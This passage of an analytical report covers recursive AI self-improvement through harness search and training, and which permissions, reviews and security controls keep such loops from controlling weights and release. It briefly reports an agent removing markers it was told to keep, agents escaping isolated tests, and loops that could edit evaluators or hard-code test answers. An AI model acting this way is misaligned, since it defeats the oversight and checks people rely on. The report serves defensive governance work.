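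For architecture, the researchers asked for new forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every part of a text with every other part, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. Linear attention takes only twice the work, but models that use it are hard to make as capable. The search started from DeltaNet, which humans designed, and about 150 notes from 100 papers. In 1,773 rounds it produced 1,350 candidates, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet. The best one beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human-designed improvements.

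About 92% of the candidates failed to beat the starting design. The winner had the best of 1,350 scores, and its lead is small enough that luck may have contributed, so it matters a lot how well the design does when researchers retrain it at a larger size.

The other two searches produced larger gains. A new procedure for cleaning training data raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and by more than 18 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. New learning algorithms beat GRPO, a common method for training models by trial and error, by up to 11.67 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME had only 30 problems, so 11.67 points is three and a half problems. The gain of up to 5.04 points on OlympiadBench is probably more reliable because that benchmark has many more problems.

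Xu and colleagues describe their results as a closed loop for AI self-improvement. Their system starts its own training runs and chooses what to test next, but it doesn't train the model that writes the programs. To close the loop, a developer would have to use the new architecture, data or algorithm to train the next model that writes them.

Using code search to improve a learning algorithm could be valuable because a better algorithm can help every model that a developer trains with it. *NeoHorse-1*, a 2026 paper on training agents, describes AI4AI-Bench as a benchmark that tests whether agents can modify training algorithms in ways that benefit later runs.

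### Traces as training data

A good harness can get a frozen model to do things it wouldn't do reliably in a worse one. A developer can then train a model to imitate the behavior recorded in the traces. Lehman's team did something similar in 2022 by training a model on the robot programs its search had produced.

In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked on the first half of this process, getting better traces from a frozen model. This team, from Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, is separate from the Meta-Harness team. Their harness is a written text rather than a program. It gives each agent a role and instructions, specifies what information the agents pass to one another, and sets when the main agent calls its helpers.

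In each round, the agents do the task once. A judge model compares the result with the previous round's result, and another model revises the harness based on the judgments so far. Each round therefore needs one run and one comparison. A search that compared every pair of ten harnesses would need ten runs and 45 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues tested this with three Claude models, all at a "high" reasoning setting, on 30 invented machine-learning tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, each requiring a complete code repository. With the revised harnesses, each model won more comparisons than it did at settings that allow more reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, the cost was up to 60% lower than with the "ultracode" setting. The agents wrote about as much text as before, and the researchers attribute the gain mainly to better information sharing among the agents.

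The paper leaves the second half of the process, training a model on these traces, to future work. Its evidence that the traces are better comes from judge models that preferred the resulting code. A judge model had also guided the revisions, so part of the gain may reflect what such models tend to rate highly. A user who improved a harness this way still couldn't start the training run, because only Anthropic can train Claude.

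Training a model on traces of successful work can make it worse at some tasks. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate successful bug fixes by Claude Opus 4.8, all in Python projects. The trained model's success rate rose from 61.0% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which is also in Python, but fell from 54.2% to 49.6% on a benchmark in other programming languages and from 58.3% to 49.1% on SWE-bench Pro, which mixes languages.

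The same researchers compared two sources of traces in a larger system that also edited the harness. The system reached 70.5% on SWE-bench Verified when the model learned from its own successes, and 67.2% when it learned from Opus's. This is encouraging for the idea of using a better harness to produce traces, since the model could then learn from its own successes.

*Harness-S* (2026) includes the training step. When a model fails a task in its ordinary harness, the system tries a group of alternative harnesses and trains the model on the behavior that succeeds. The updated model then provides new evidence about where the alternatives are most useful. Training changes the model that does the tasks, but the learning algorithm, the evaluator and the group of harnesses stay fixed.

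Whether this kind of loop counts as self-improvement depends on which model learns. Weng discusses Autodata, an agent that writes problems that a strong model can solve and a weak one can't. These problems are then used to train the weak model. Weng considers this closer to distillation, in which one model learns from a better one, because the strong model never improves.

### Updating the harness and weights together

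In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues at the startup Hexo Labs gave an agent control over both kinds of change. The task agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. After each attempt, a "Feedback-Agent" running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the trace and chooses whether to rewrite the harness or train the model. If it chooses training, it also picks the learning algorithm. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, while the original weights stay fixed.

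In the three experiments, the Feedback-Agent edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training:

| Task | Starting harness | After harness edits | After training too | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing a GPU kernel (microseconds, lower is better) | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
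| Cleaning up gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The Feedback-Agent chose to start these training runs, so SIA has the most direct control over weights of the systems here. But the agent didn't get better at making these choices, since Claude's weights never changed. The SIA paper suggests training the agent as future work.

The results are hard to trust. On the legal task, the model wrote programs that classified the cases, and training rewarded programs that did well. Hebbar and colleagues call the 913 test cases held out, but they also say that each program ran on them during training. If so, the test cases guided the training, and 70.1% may overstate how well the system would do on new cases.

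In the kernel experiment, harness search produced a kernel more than ten times slower than the best existing one, which left training a lot to improve. In the gene experiment, the main gain after training came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values. Hebbar and colleagues emphasize that no amount of harness editing had produced those lines. But a harness search could in principle have found them, and the table doesn't include a harness-only search that ran as long as the combined system.

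Weng also has doubts about the weak baselines and the use of a much stronger model to guide a weaker one. She finds the direction interesting but calls the evidence provisional.

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, ran a better-controlled experiment. Their system, Self-HPO, uses the same Qwen model to fix bugs and to write edits to its harness. It alternates between two steps:

$$H_{t+1} = \text{best of } H_t \text{ and six edits written by } P_t, \qquad P_{t+1} = \text{RL}(P_t,\, H_{t+1})$$

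Here $H$ is the harness, $P$ is the model, and RL is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In the first step, the frozen model analyzes its failures and proposes new harnesses. In the second, it trains inside the best one. The retrained model then proposes the next harness, using the tasks it never solved during training as the search set.

The training method, a version of GRPO, explains why a better harness can help the model learn. The model attempts the same task several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct fix and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then receives

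$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation for the group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successful behavior more likely and the failed behavior less so. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. A harness that gets even one attempt to succeed turns the task into useful training data. Near the end of training, 6.5% of the groups in Self-HPO had no successes, while the share was mostly 11% to 17% when the model trained in its original harness.

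The researchers ran two rounds, with 50 training updates in each. The training set contained 2,484 tasks, and the benchmarks were separate:

| What changed | SWE-bench Verified | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Harness only | 65.2% | 60.1% |
| Weights only | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Both (Self-HPO) | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| Harness only, edits by Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 63.5% |
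| Both, edits by Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 66.3% |

Changing both the harness and the weights helped more than changing either alone on all three benchmarks. However, harness edits by Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Self-HPO and required no training. A team that can pay for a strong model to propose harness edits could therefore get most of the gain without changing the weights.

The new weights worked best with the new harness. After the first round, the retrained model solved 67.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the harness it had trained with, but only 61.7% in the original one, hardly more than before training. After the second round, it solved 64.4% in the original harness, compared with 67.5% for the model trained only in that harness. Hebbar and colleagues warn of this kind of dependence, in which the harness and weights adapt to each other and to the same evaluator, so that changing one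 can make the other work less well.

Self-HPO comes closest of these systems to improving the model that does the searching, because the retrained model writes the next round's harness edits. There is little evidence yet that training made the model better at writing them. The harness it wrote in the second round raised its score only from 67.8% to 68.6%, which is within the noise. A direct test would have the original Qwen model also write the second round of edits and compare the results.

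*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in combining the two. According to Wei and colleagues, its reinforcement learning rewards harness edits among other actions, so the model trains directly on changing its harness.

### How far have the laboratories gone?

Most of the systems above come from small research projects. The large AI companies have published some measures of how much their models contribute to AI research, but these rarely separate the four routes.

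Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. This is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at optimizing training code, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The score depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code they use for their largest models.

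In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the trend may be more reliable than the exact share. The company has said it has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

These findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times, even if Claude finished that work instantly. The calculation leaves out any help from Claude with the other 74% and any experiments that people would not otherwise have tried. It also assumes that the work Claude leads was holding up the rest. A team that has to wait for chips to run its experiments won't gain much from writing code faster.

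OpenAI has published figures on how much its median researcher spends on coding agents, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the chart. Daily spending was close to zero in February 2026, around \$150 in June, and around \$600 by late August. Willison guesses that the summer jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use agents, and it could rise quickly even if most of the extra work did not matter.

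### The harness as a first step

Weng predicts that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to begin with a model rewriting its own weights. She expects harnesses to improve first, relying less on hand-written rules and more on general methods. Good harnesses would then let agents do research on training, which would lead to better models. Those models would need only simpler harnesses, and could eventually do much of what the harness does now themselves. Weng compares this to prompt engineering, where many old tricks became unnecessary as models improved, although people still had to explain what they wanted.

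The evidence fits the first part of this argument fairly well. Harness edits are easy to test and undo, and there are many more examples of useful harness search than of agents improving the training of large models. The evidence that harness improvements become part of the model is weaker. When Wei and colleagues returned Qwen to the original harness, it kept some of its gain, but less than the model trained in that harness throughout had gained.

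Weng also points out that self-improvement loops work best when a program can score the result quickly and objectively. Many research questions can't be scored this way, and it can take years to find out whether an idea was important. A harness search that makes an agent better at speeding up kernels may not make it much better at choosing what to study.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

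Weng's argument is about the order of events, and she says it is hard to forecast how much self-improvement will rely on harnesses. Cunningham and eight other economists try to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed constant.

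Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, and $C$ is the capability of the resulting models. The rate at which efficiency improves is $\dot{A}$. Progress accelerates by itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is well below 1 in most industries, because the easy discoveries come first. The second term covers the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find further improvements.

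Suppose the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, so each percentage gain takes longer than the last unless people add more researchers or chips. If a 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.7% instead, the sum would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. Better harnesses could cause that increase by letting the same models do more useful research.

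The loop's overall effect is the product of its two links, so one weak link can hold it back. AI could get much better at writing training code and still run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Anthropic's training-code task also measures a narrow capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such capabilities, which include scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy.

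The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would be self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would rise by a factor of about 2.4 at 9% per point and 4.0 at 15%.

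The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and a moderate error in those reports could move it much closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration might not last, because a shortage of computing power or data could weaken the loop again.

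In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. In their paper, the economists ask AI companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

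## Which permissions keep a search loop from controlling weights and release?

The search that improved Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing agent had to read traces, write new harness code, run it and see some of the scores. It didn't need permission to start a training run, open Gemini's weight files or decide which version of Gemini customers get. A team that sets up such a search can withhold those permissions, but it must also make sure the loop doesn't gain them another way.

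### Ten permissions

The table divides the work around the bug-fixing agent into ten permissions. Merging a candidate makes it the official version of the harness, and deploying it runs that version on real bug reports. The last three rows concern the model rather than the harness.

| Permission | Who should hold it | What follows if the loop holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Read traces | The loop, for search tasks only | It can diagnose failures, but traces from held-out tasks would let it fit the final test |
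| Write a candidate | The loop, within the harness files | It can do its job, but wider access would let it edit the code that checks it |
| Run a candidate in isolation | The loop, through a service that people control | A bad candidate mostly wastes computing, as long as the isolation works |
| See test scores | The loop for the search set, people for the held-out set | Held-out tasks become part of the search set once their scores guide it |
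| Edit the evaluator | The people who maintain the tests | It can raise its score without fixing more bugs |
| Merge a candidate | Reviewers who didn't write it | A faulty candidate can become the basis for all later work |
| Deploy the harness | An operations team | Code that no person has approved runs on real projects |
| Start a training run | The model's developer | It can produce new weights and spend a large computing budget |
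| Read or replace weights | A few custodians, acting in pairs | It can copy the model or substitute a different one |
| Approve release | A named person at the developer | Nobody else decides whether a new model is ready for use |

A harness search can run with only the first four permissions, within the limits in the table. Some of the other permissions are much more dangerous together than alone. If a loop can merge code but can't edit the evaluator, its candidates still have to pass the tests. A loop that can only edit the evaluator can produce misleading scores, but a reviewer has a chance to notice before anything is merged. A loop with both permissions can merge any code it likes, because it can change the evaluator to pass it.

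Systems such as SIA and Self-HPO train a model during the search, so they need some way to start training runs. Their operators can still restrict those runs to one small model, a fixed computing budget and a separate folder for the results. The search could then produce new weights without replacing the ones in use.

### Limits and instructions

A team can tell the proposer not to edit the evaluator, or it can run the proposer under an account that has no permission to change the evaluator's files. An instruction works only if the model follows it every time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the researchers told the agent to leave the markers in its record alone, but one version removed them.

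A limit enforced by the environment still works when the model ignores its instructions. In HarnessOpt-Bench, for example, Ursekar and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the proposer's sandbox. For the bug-fixing search, the proposer could be given write access to only the four harness files. A separate service would copy those files, run the candidate in a fresh sandbox and return the permitted scores and traces.

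The candidate harness needs limits as well as the proposer, because a harness is a program that can use whatever access its machine provides. If the test machine stores a password for the company's training system, any candidate that runs there could use it to start a training run. The loop effectively has that permission, even though nobody meant to grant it. Someone has to check which files, passwords and networks the code can reach, because a written list of permissions wouldn't reveal this kind of access.

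AI agents escaped supposedly isolated tests in 2026, so isolation alone is not enough. A team can limit the damage from an escape by keeping passwords for training and deployment off the test machines and by requiring a person's approval in a separate system.

Instructions are still useful for rules the environment can't enforce. For example, file permissions can keep a proposer from changing the evaluator, but not from writing a lookup table of answers to the visible tests.

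### Two people for each merge

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no person or program can complete it alone. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard that applies this idea to software, aims to prevent tampering at every step between writing code and using it. In one of its examples, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, changed it to redirect money to themself. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

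At the strictest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the official version of a program. Trusted persons must be human, so approval from two AI models wouldn't satisfy the rule. If an AI system writes a candidate, either two people must review it, or one person must submit it and another must review it.

The approval applies only to the final version, so any later edit by the loop needs another review. It also applies only to a particular branch, so a harness approved for an experimental branch needs separate approval for the branch that customers use.

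SLSA lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from the usual two-party review, giving the program permanent permission to merge changes. Examples include Dependabot, which updates software libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. To qualify, a robot must have code that nobody can influence unilaterally.

A fixed gate program could meet that condition if two people had to approve every change to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents could not, because they rewrite the code that produces their later edits. The exception also seems a poor fit for a search loop that does meet the condition, because the loop writes new code whose effects may surprise its operators, while a program that moves existing code does much the same thing every time.

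### From approved code to running code

A review is useful only if the approved code is the code that runs. A build turns source code into a package that a computer can run, and someone could tamper with the package during or after the build. In the SolarWinds attack, one of SLSA's examples, attackers got into the company's build system and inserted malicious code during each build, so reviewers could not have found it by reading the official source code.

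Signed builds make this kind of tampering harder. SLSA's *Build* requirements have three levels. At the first, each package comes with a record of how it was built, but the record is easy to forge. At the second, a hosted build service creates the record and adds a digital signature, which lets users verify that the service produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. At the third, the service also keeps the secret signing key away from the build steps the package's author controls, and prevents one build from influencing another.

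The third level matters for a search loop because a candidate might include its own build instructions. If those instructions could read the signing key, they could sign a false record of the candidate's origin. The third level prevents them from reading the key, so the deployment system can reject any harness whose signed record doesn't match a version that people approved.

A signature does not show that the harness works well. SLSA does not cover code quality, so a harness that passed a faulty test and a careless review would still get a valid signature.

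Staged rollout limits the harm from faults that everyone missed. The operations team gives the new harness a small share of the work, watches the results and increases the share in steps. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 bug reports a day, and the new harness deletes an important file in one run out of 200. If it gets 1% of the work for a week, it will do 700 runs and delete three or four files on average. The chance of at least one deletion is 97%. If it got all the work, it would delete about 350 files in the same week.

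A single day at 1% would be too short, because the chance of at least one deletion would be only 39%. The team also has to check for deleted files, since a rollout reveals only the problems that someone measures. If the loop itself can increase the share, it has permission to deploy, just in smaller steps.

### Change records and rollback

SLSA's *Source* track requires a permanent history of the code at its second level and above. The system has to record each change when it happens, including who made it and which checks were in force, and block commands that rewrite the history. If someone switches off a check, even for an afternoon, the organization can claim that the check has been continuous only from a later version.

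The record of each merge in a harness search should include the code, the versions of the model and evaluator, and the scores that justified the merge. If a team discovers in March that its evaluator has been faulty since January, it can then find every merge that relied on the bad scores. Without the evaluator versions, it might have to retest everything. The loop can add entries to these records, but it shouldn't be able to edit or delete them.

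Rolling back a harness usually means deploying the previous version. This is harder if the search has also changed the weights, since the two may work well only together. After its first round of training, for example, the model in Wei's experiment lost most of its gain when it ran in the original harness. To return to a known state, a team has to keep the old weights and restore them along with the old harness.

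Rolling back to the old version won't recover a customer's deleted files, undo a leak of the weights, or fix any other models that trained on the faulty model's output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can require retraining to fix. So a change to training code deserves more careful review before it is merged than a change to a harness, even if both are only a few lines long.

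### Access to weights

RAND (2024) published an early framework for protecting weights in a report based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The framework describes five security levels, from a system that can stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments.

The second level keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored servers. The third is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. It gives fewer people access, calls for more than one person to authorize sensitive actions, and lets users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The fourth adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave and requires SLSA Level 3 for all software.

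These measures would interfere very little with a harness search. The loop sends text to the model and gets text back, so it never needs to read the weights. RAND says most uses of a model don't require reading the weights either.

RAND's framework covers only theft and copying of weights, not tampering with them. A limit on outgoing data slows theft, since copying 2 terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days. But it doesn't stop an intruder from replacing the weights, because that doesn't require sending anything out. To prevent tampering, a developer has to restrict who can write to the weight files, and can also compare a digital fingerprint of the files with the approved one each time the model starts.

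Later work has applied some of RAND's ideas and extended others. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for its weights, including two-person approval for access, a list of permitted programs and limits on outgoing data. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

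A second RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A search over training code can produce such insights without accessing a large model's weights, so the search's archive may need protection too.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed rules for RAND's fifth security level, including protection against tampering. One of its main examples is a laboratory close to fully automating its research. The draft places protected weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network where models train and run. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

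Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, and their code doesn't need a full human review. Under these rules, a search loop could write a faster training kernel and test it on a small, unprotected model, but it couldn't use the kernel on protected weights until the kernel had passed the required tests and been signed. The draft also requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance.

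This is close to the division of permissions in the table, but a search that tries thousands of learning algorithms on a protected model would have to get each one tested and signed, which could remove most of the advantage of automation. The standard is also a first draft. It says that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, and that defenses against governments would help against this, but it doesn't yet include measures designed for threats from the model itself.

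### Authority that nobody decided to grant

In the bug-fixing experiment, an edit took effect if it passed an automated check with fixed conditions. A team that connects a similar check to its official code gives the loop permission to merge any edit that scores above a threshold. This may be reasonable for a small harness used only in tests. But the rule usually stays in place when someone adds files to the harness, gives the agent a new tool or starts using the harness for customers. The loop can then make more important changes, even though nobody has decided that the check is good enough for them.

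A gate based on a few tasks can also accept candidates that are worse than the current harness. Suppose it accepts any candidate that fixes at least as many of eight bugs as the current harness. The current harness has a true success rate of 30%, and a candidate has a rate of 20%. If both try every bug once, independently, the gate accepts the worse candidate 43% of the time. If the loop submits five such candidates and the gate makes a fresh comparison for each, it has a 94% chance of accepting at least one.

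A team that finds a score too crude may also ask a model to review the changes, but a model that reviews its own changes may overlook its mistakes. Suppose 5% of changes have a serious fault. If the reviewer misses a fifth of these faults, 1% of all changes pass review with a serious fault. If it misses four-fifths because it shares the writer's misunderstanding, the figure rises to 4%, close to the 5% that would get through with no review.

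These numbers are illustrative, and the real overlap could be much smaller. Zhao's group got mixed results when they added self-review to a search. If the reviewer's approval also counts toward the score, the search will favor candidates that this reviewer tends to accept, whether or not they are correct.

Some researchers at AI companies already rely on models to read code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A pseudonymous colleague of his wrote that people there have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. Two people's remarks can't show how common the practice is, but someone who works this way may have only formal authority over a change.

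### When reviewers can't keep up

Authority can also shift because there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

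The researchers followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

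The company as a whole also had more people writing code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, which doubled the load on each one.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
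| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose faster than their percentage because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. A later period of the same length would have had 310 pull requests, about 99 of them without human review, which is nine times as many. This assumes that the review figures and the total cover the same months, which is only approximately true.

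By the same calculation, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may approve a small change without comment, but the typical change had become larger.

Human review had already declined by the time the company decided, late in the study, to let some changes through automatically. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by sending work around human reviewers rather than by getting them to review faster.

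The study found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. This is some evidence that automated review can work for ordinary software, although these measures can miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. An undetected error in training code could also do more harm than one in a customer-support product.

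This was one company with an unusually strong commitment to AI and no spending limits on AI tools, and its engineers were using coding assistants rather than running search loops. Evidence from open-source projects is similar. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research in which many AI-generated pull requests had no review and automated agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

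A search loop need not create this much work, because people have to review only the candidates it proposes to merge, even though it may test thousands. The winning harness in the HarnessFlow search on SWE-bench Verified, for example, contained four edits, which two people could read carefully. The review load becomes a problem when many loops run continuously or when each winner rewrites hundreds of lines.

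The team also has to decide what happens to a change that nobody has had time to review. If the change waits, a shortage of reviewers slows the loop down. If it merges automatically after a day or two, a shortage of reviewers lets the loop merge its changes without review. A team under pressure to meet a target for merged changes, like the company in He's study, has a strong reason to choose automatic merging.

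Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on whether reviewers still understand what they approve. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, those people would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release and require it to roll back affected releases.

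The researchers haven't tested this proposal. Auditors would examine only a sample of changes, so they would be much better at finding a widespread problem than a rare one. If a team couldn't explain 10% of its merged changes, 20 random audits would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance would fall to 18% if it couldn't explain 1%. A developer would do better to audit every one of the few changes that can alter a large model's weights.

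## What do company policies and laws require?

Company policies and laws only partly limit a developer's choice of who holds these permissions. The policies leave the final decision on training and release to the developer's own executives. The American laws mostly require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, without requiring anyone's permission to train or release a model. Most of these rules apply to models, so they often don't cover a search that improves only the harness.

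### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and the dangers of its models, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with training or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Those two bodies must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

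The policy doesn't require a new Risk Report before each training run or release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analyzed. Staff could therefore be using a model for some time before outsiders learn about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, which is more than the policy requires.

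Either of two conditions meets the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities advance at twice the baseline rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI or the rate it would expect without that help, whichever is higher.

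Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. At twice that rate, the gain over a year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because research also depends on computing power.

Anthropic may be close to the policy's threshold for accelerated progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. A few days later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold,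 which concerns capabilities as a whole and requires that automation be a plausible cause. Skeptics quoted in the essay point out that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop training. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, test its models' behavior more thoroughly and invest in security research. It must also get an outside review if redactions leave readers of the public report unable to judge its conclusions. The policy recommends, but doesn't require, a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to make a strong argument that neither its staff nor its models would cause a catastrophe.

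An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) commits the company to delay a model that crosses the threshold in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but the commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition seems likely to hold, because several companies are close together and their safeguards are uneven.

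Earlier policies were firmer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies' early policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its research threshold in February was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, the company had changed the threshold to measure acceleration against the fastest sustained rate, which is probably a higher bar. The board has to approve such changes after consulting the trust, but no one outside the company has to approve them.

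### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and made major revisions in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The revised version sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024.

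At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which has no automatic halt. But OpenAI's threshold is harder to reach, at five times the 2024 pace compared with twice Anthropic's baseline. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that the 2025 revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

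OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's models and reports to its leadership and a committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The group advises the leadership, which makes the decisions.

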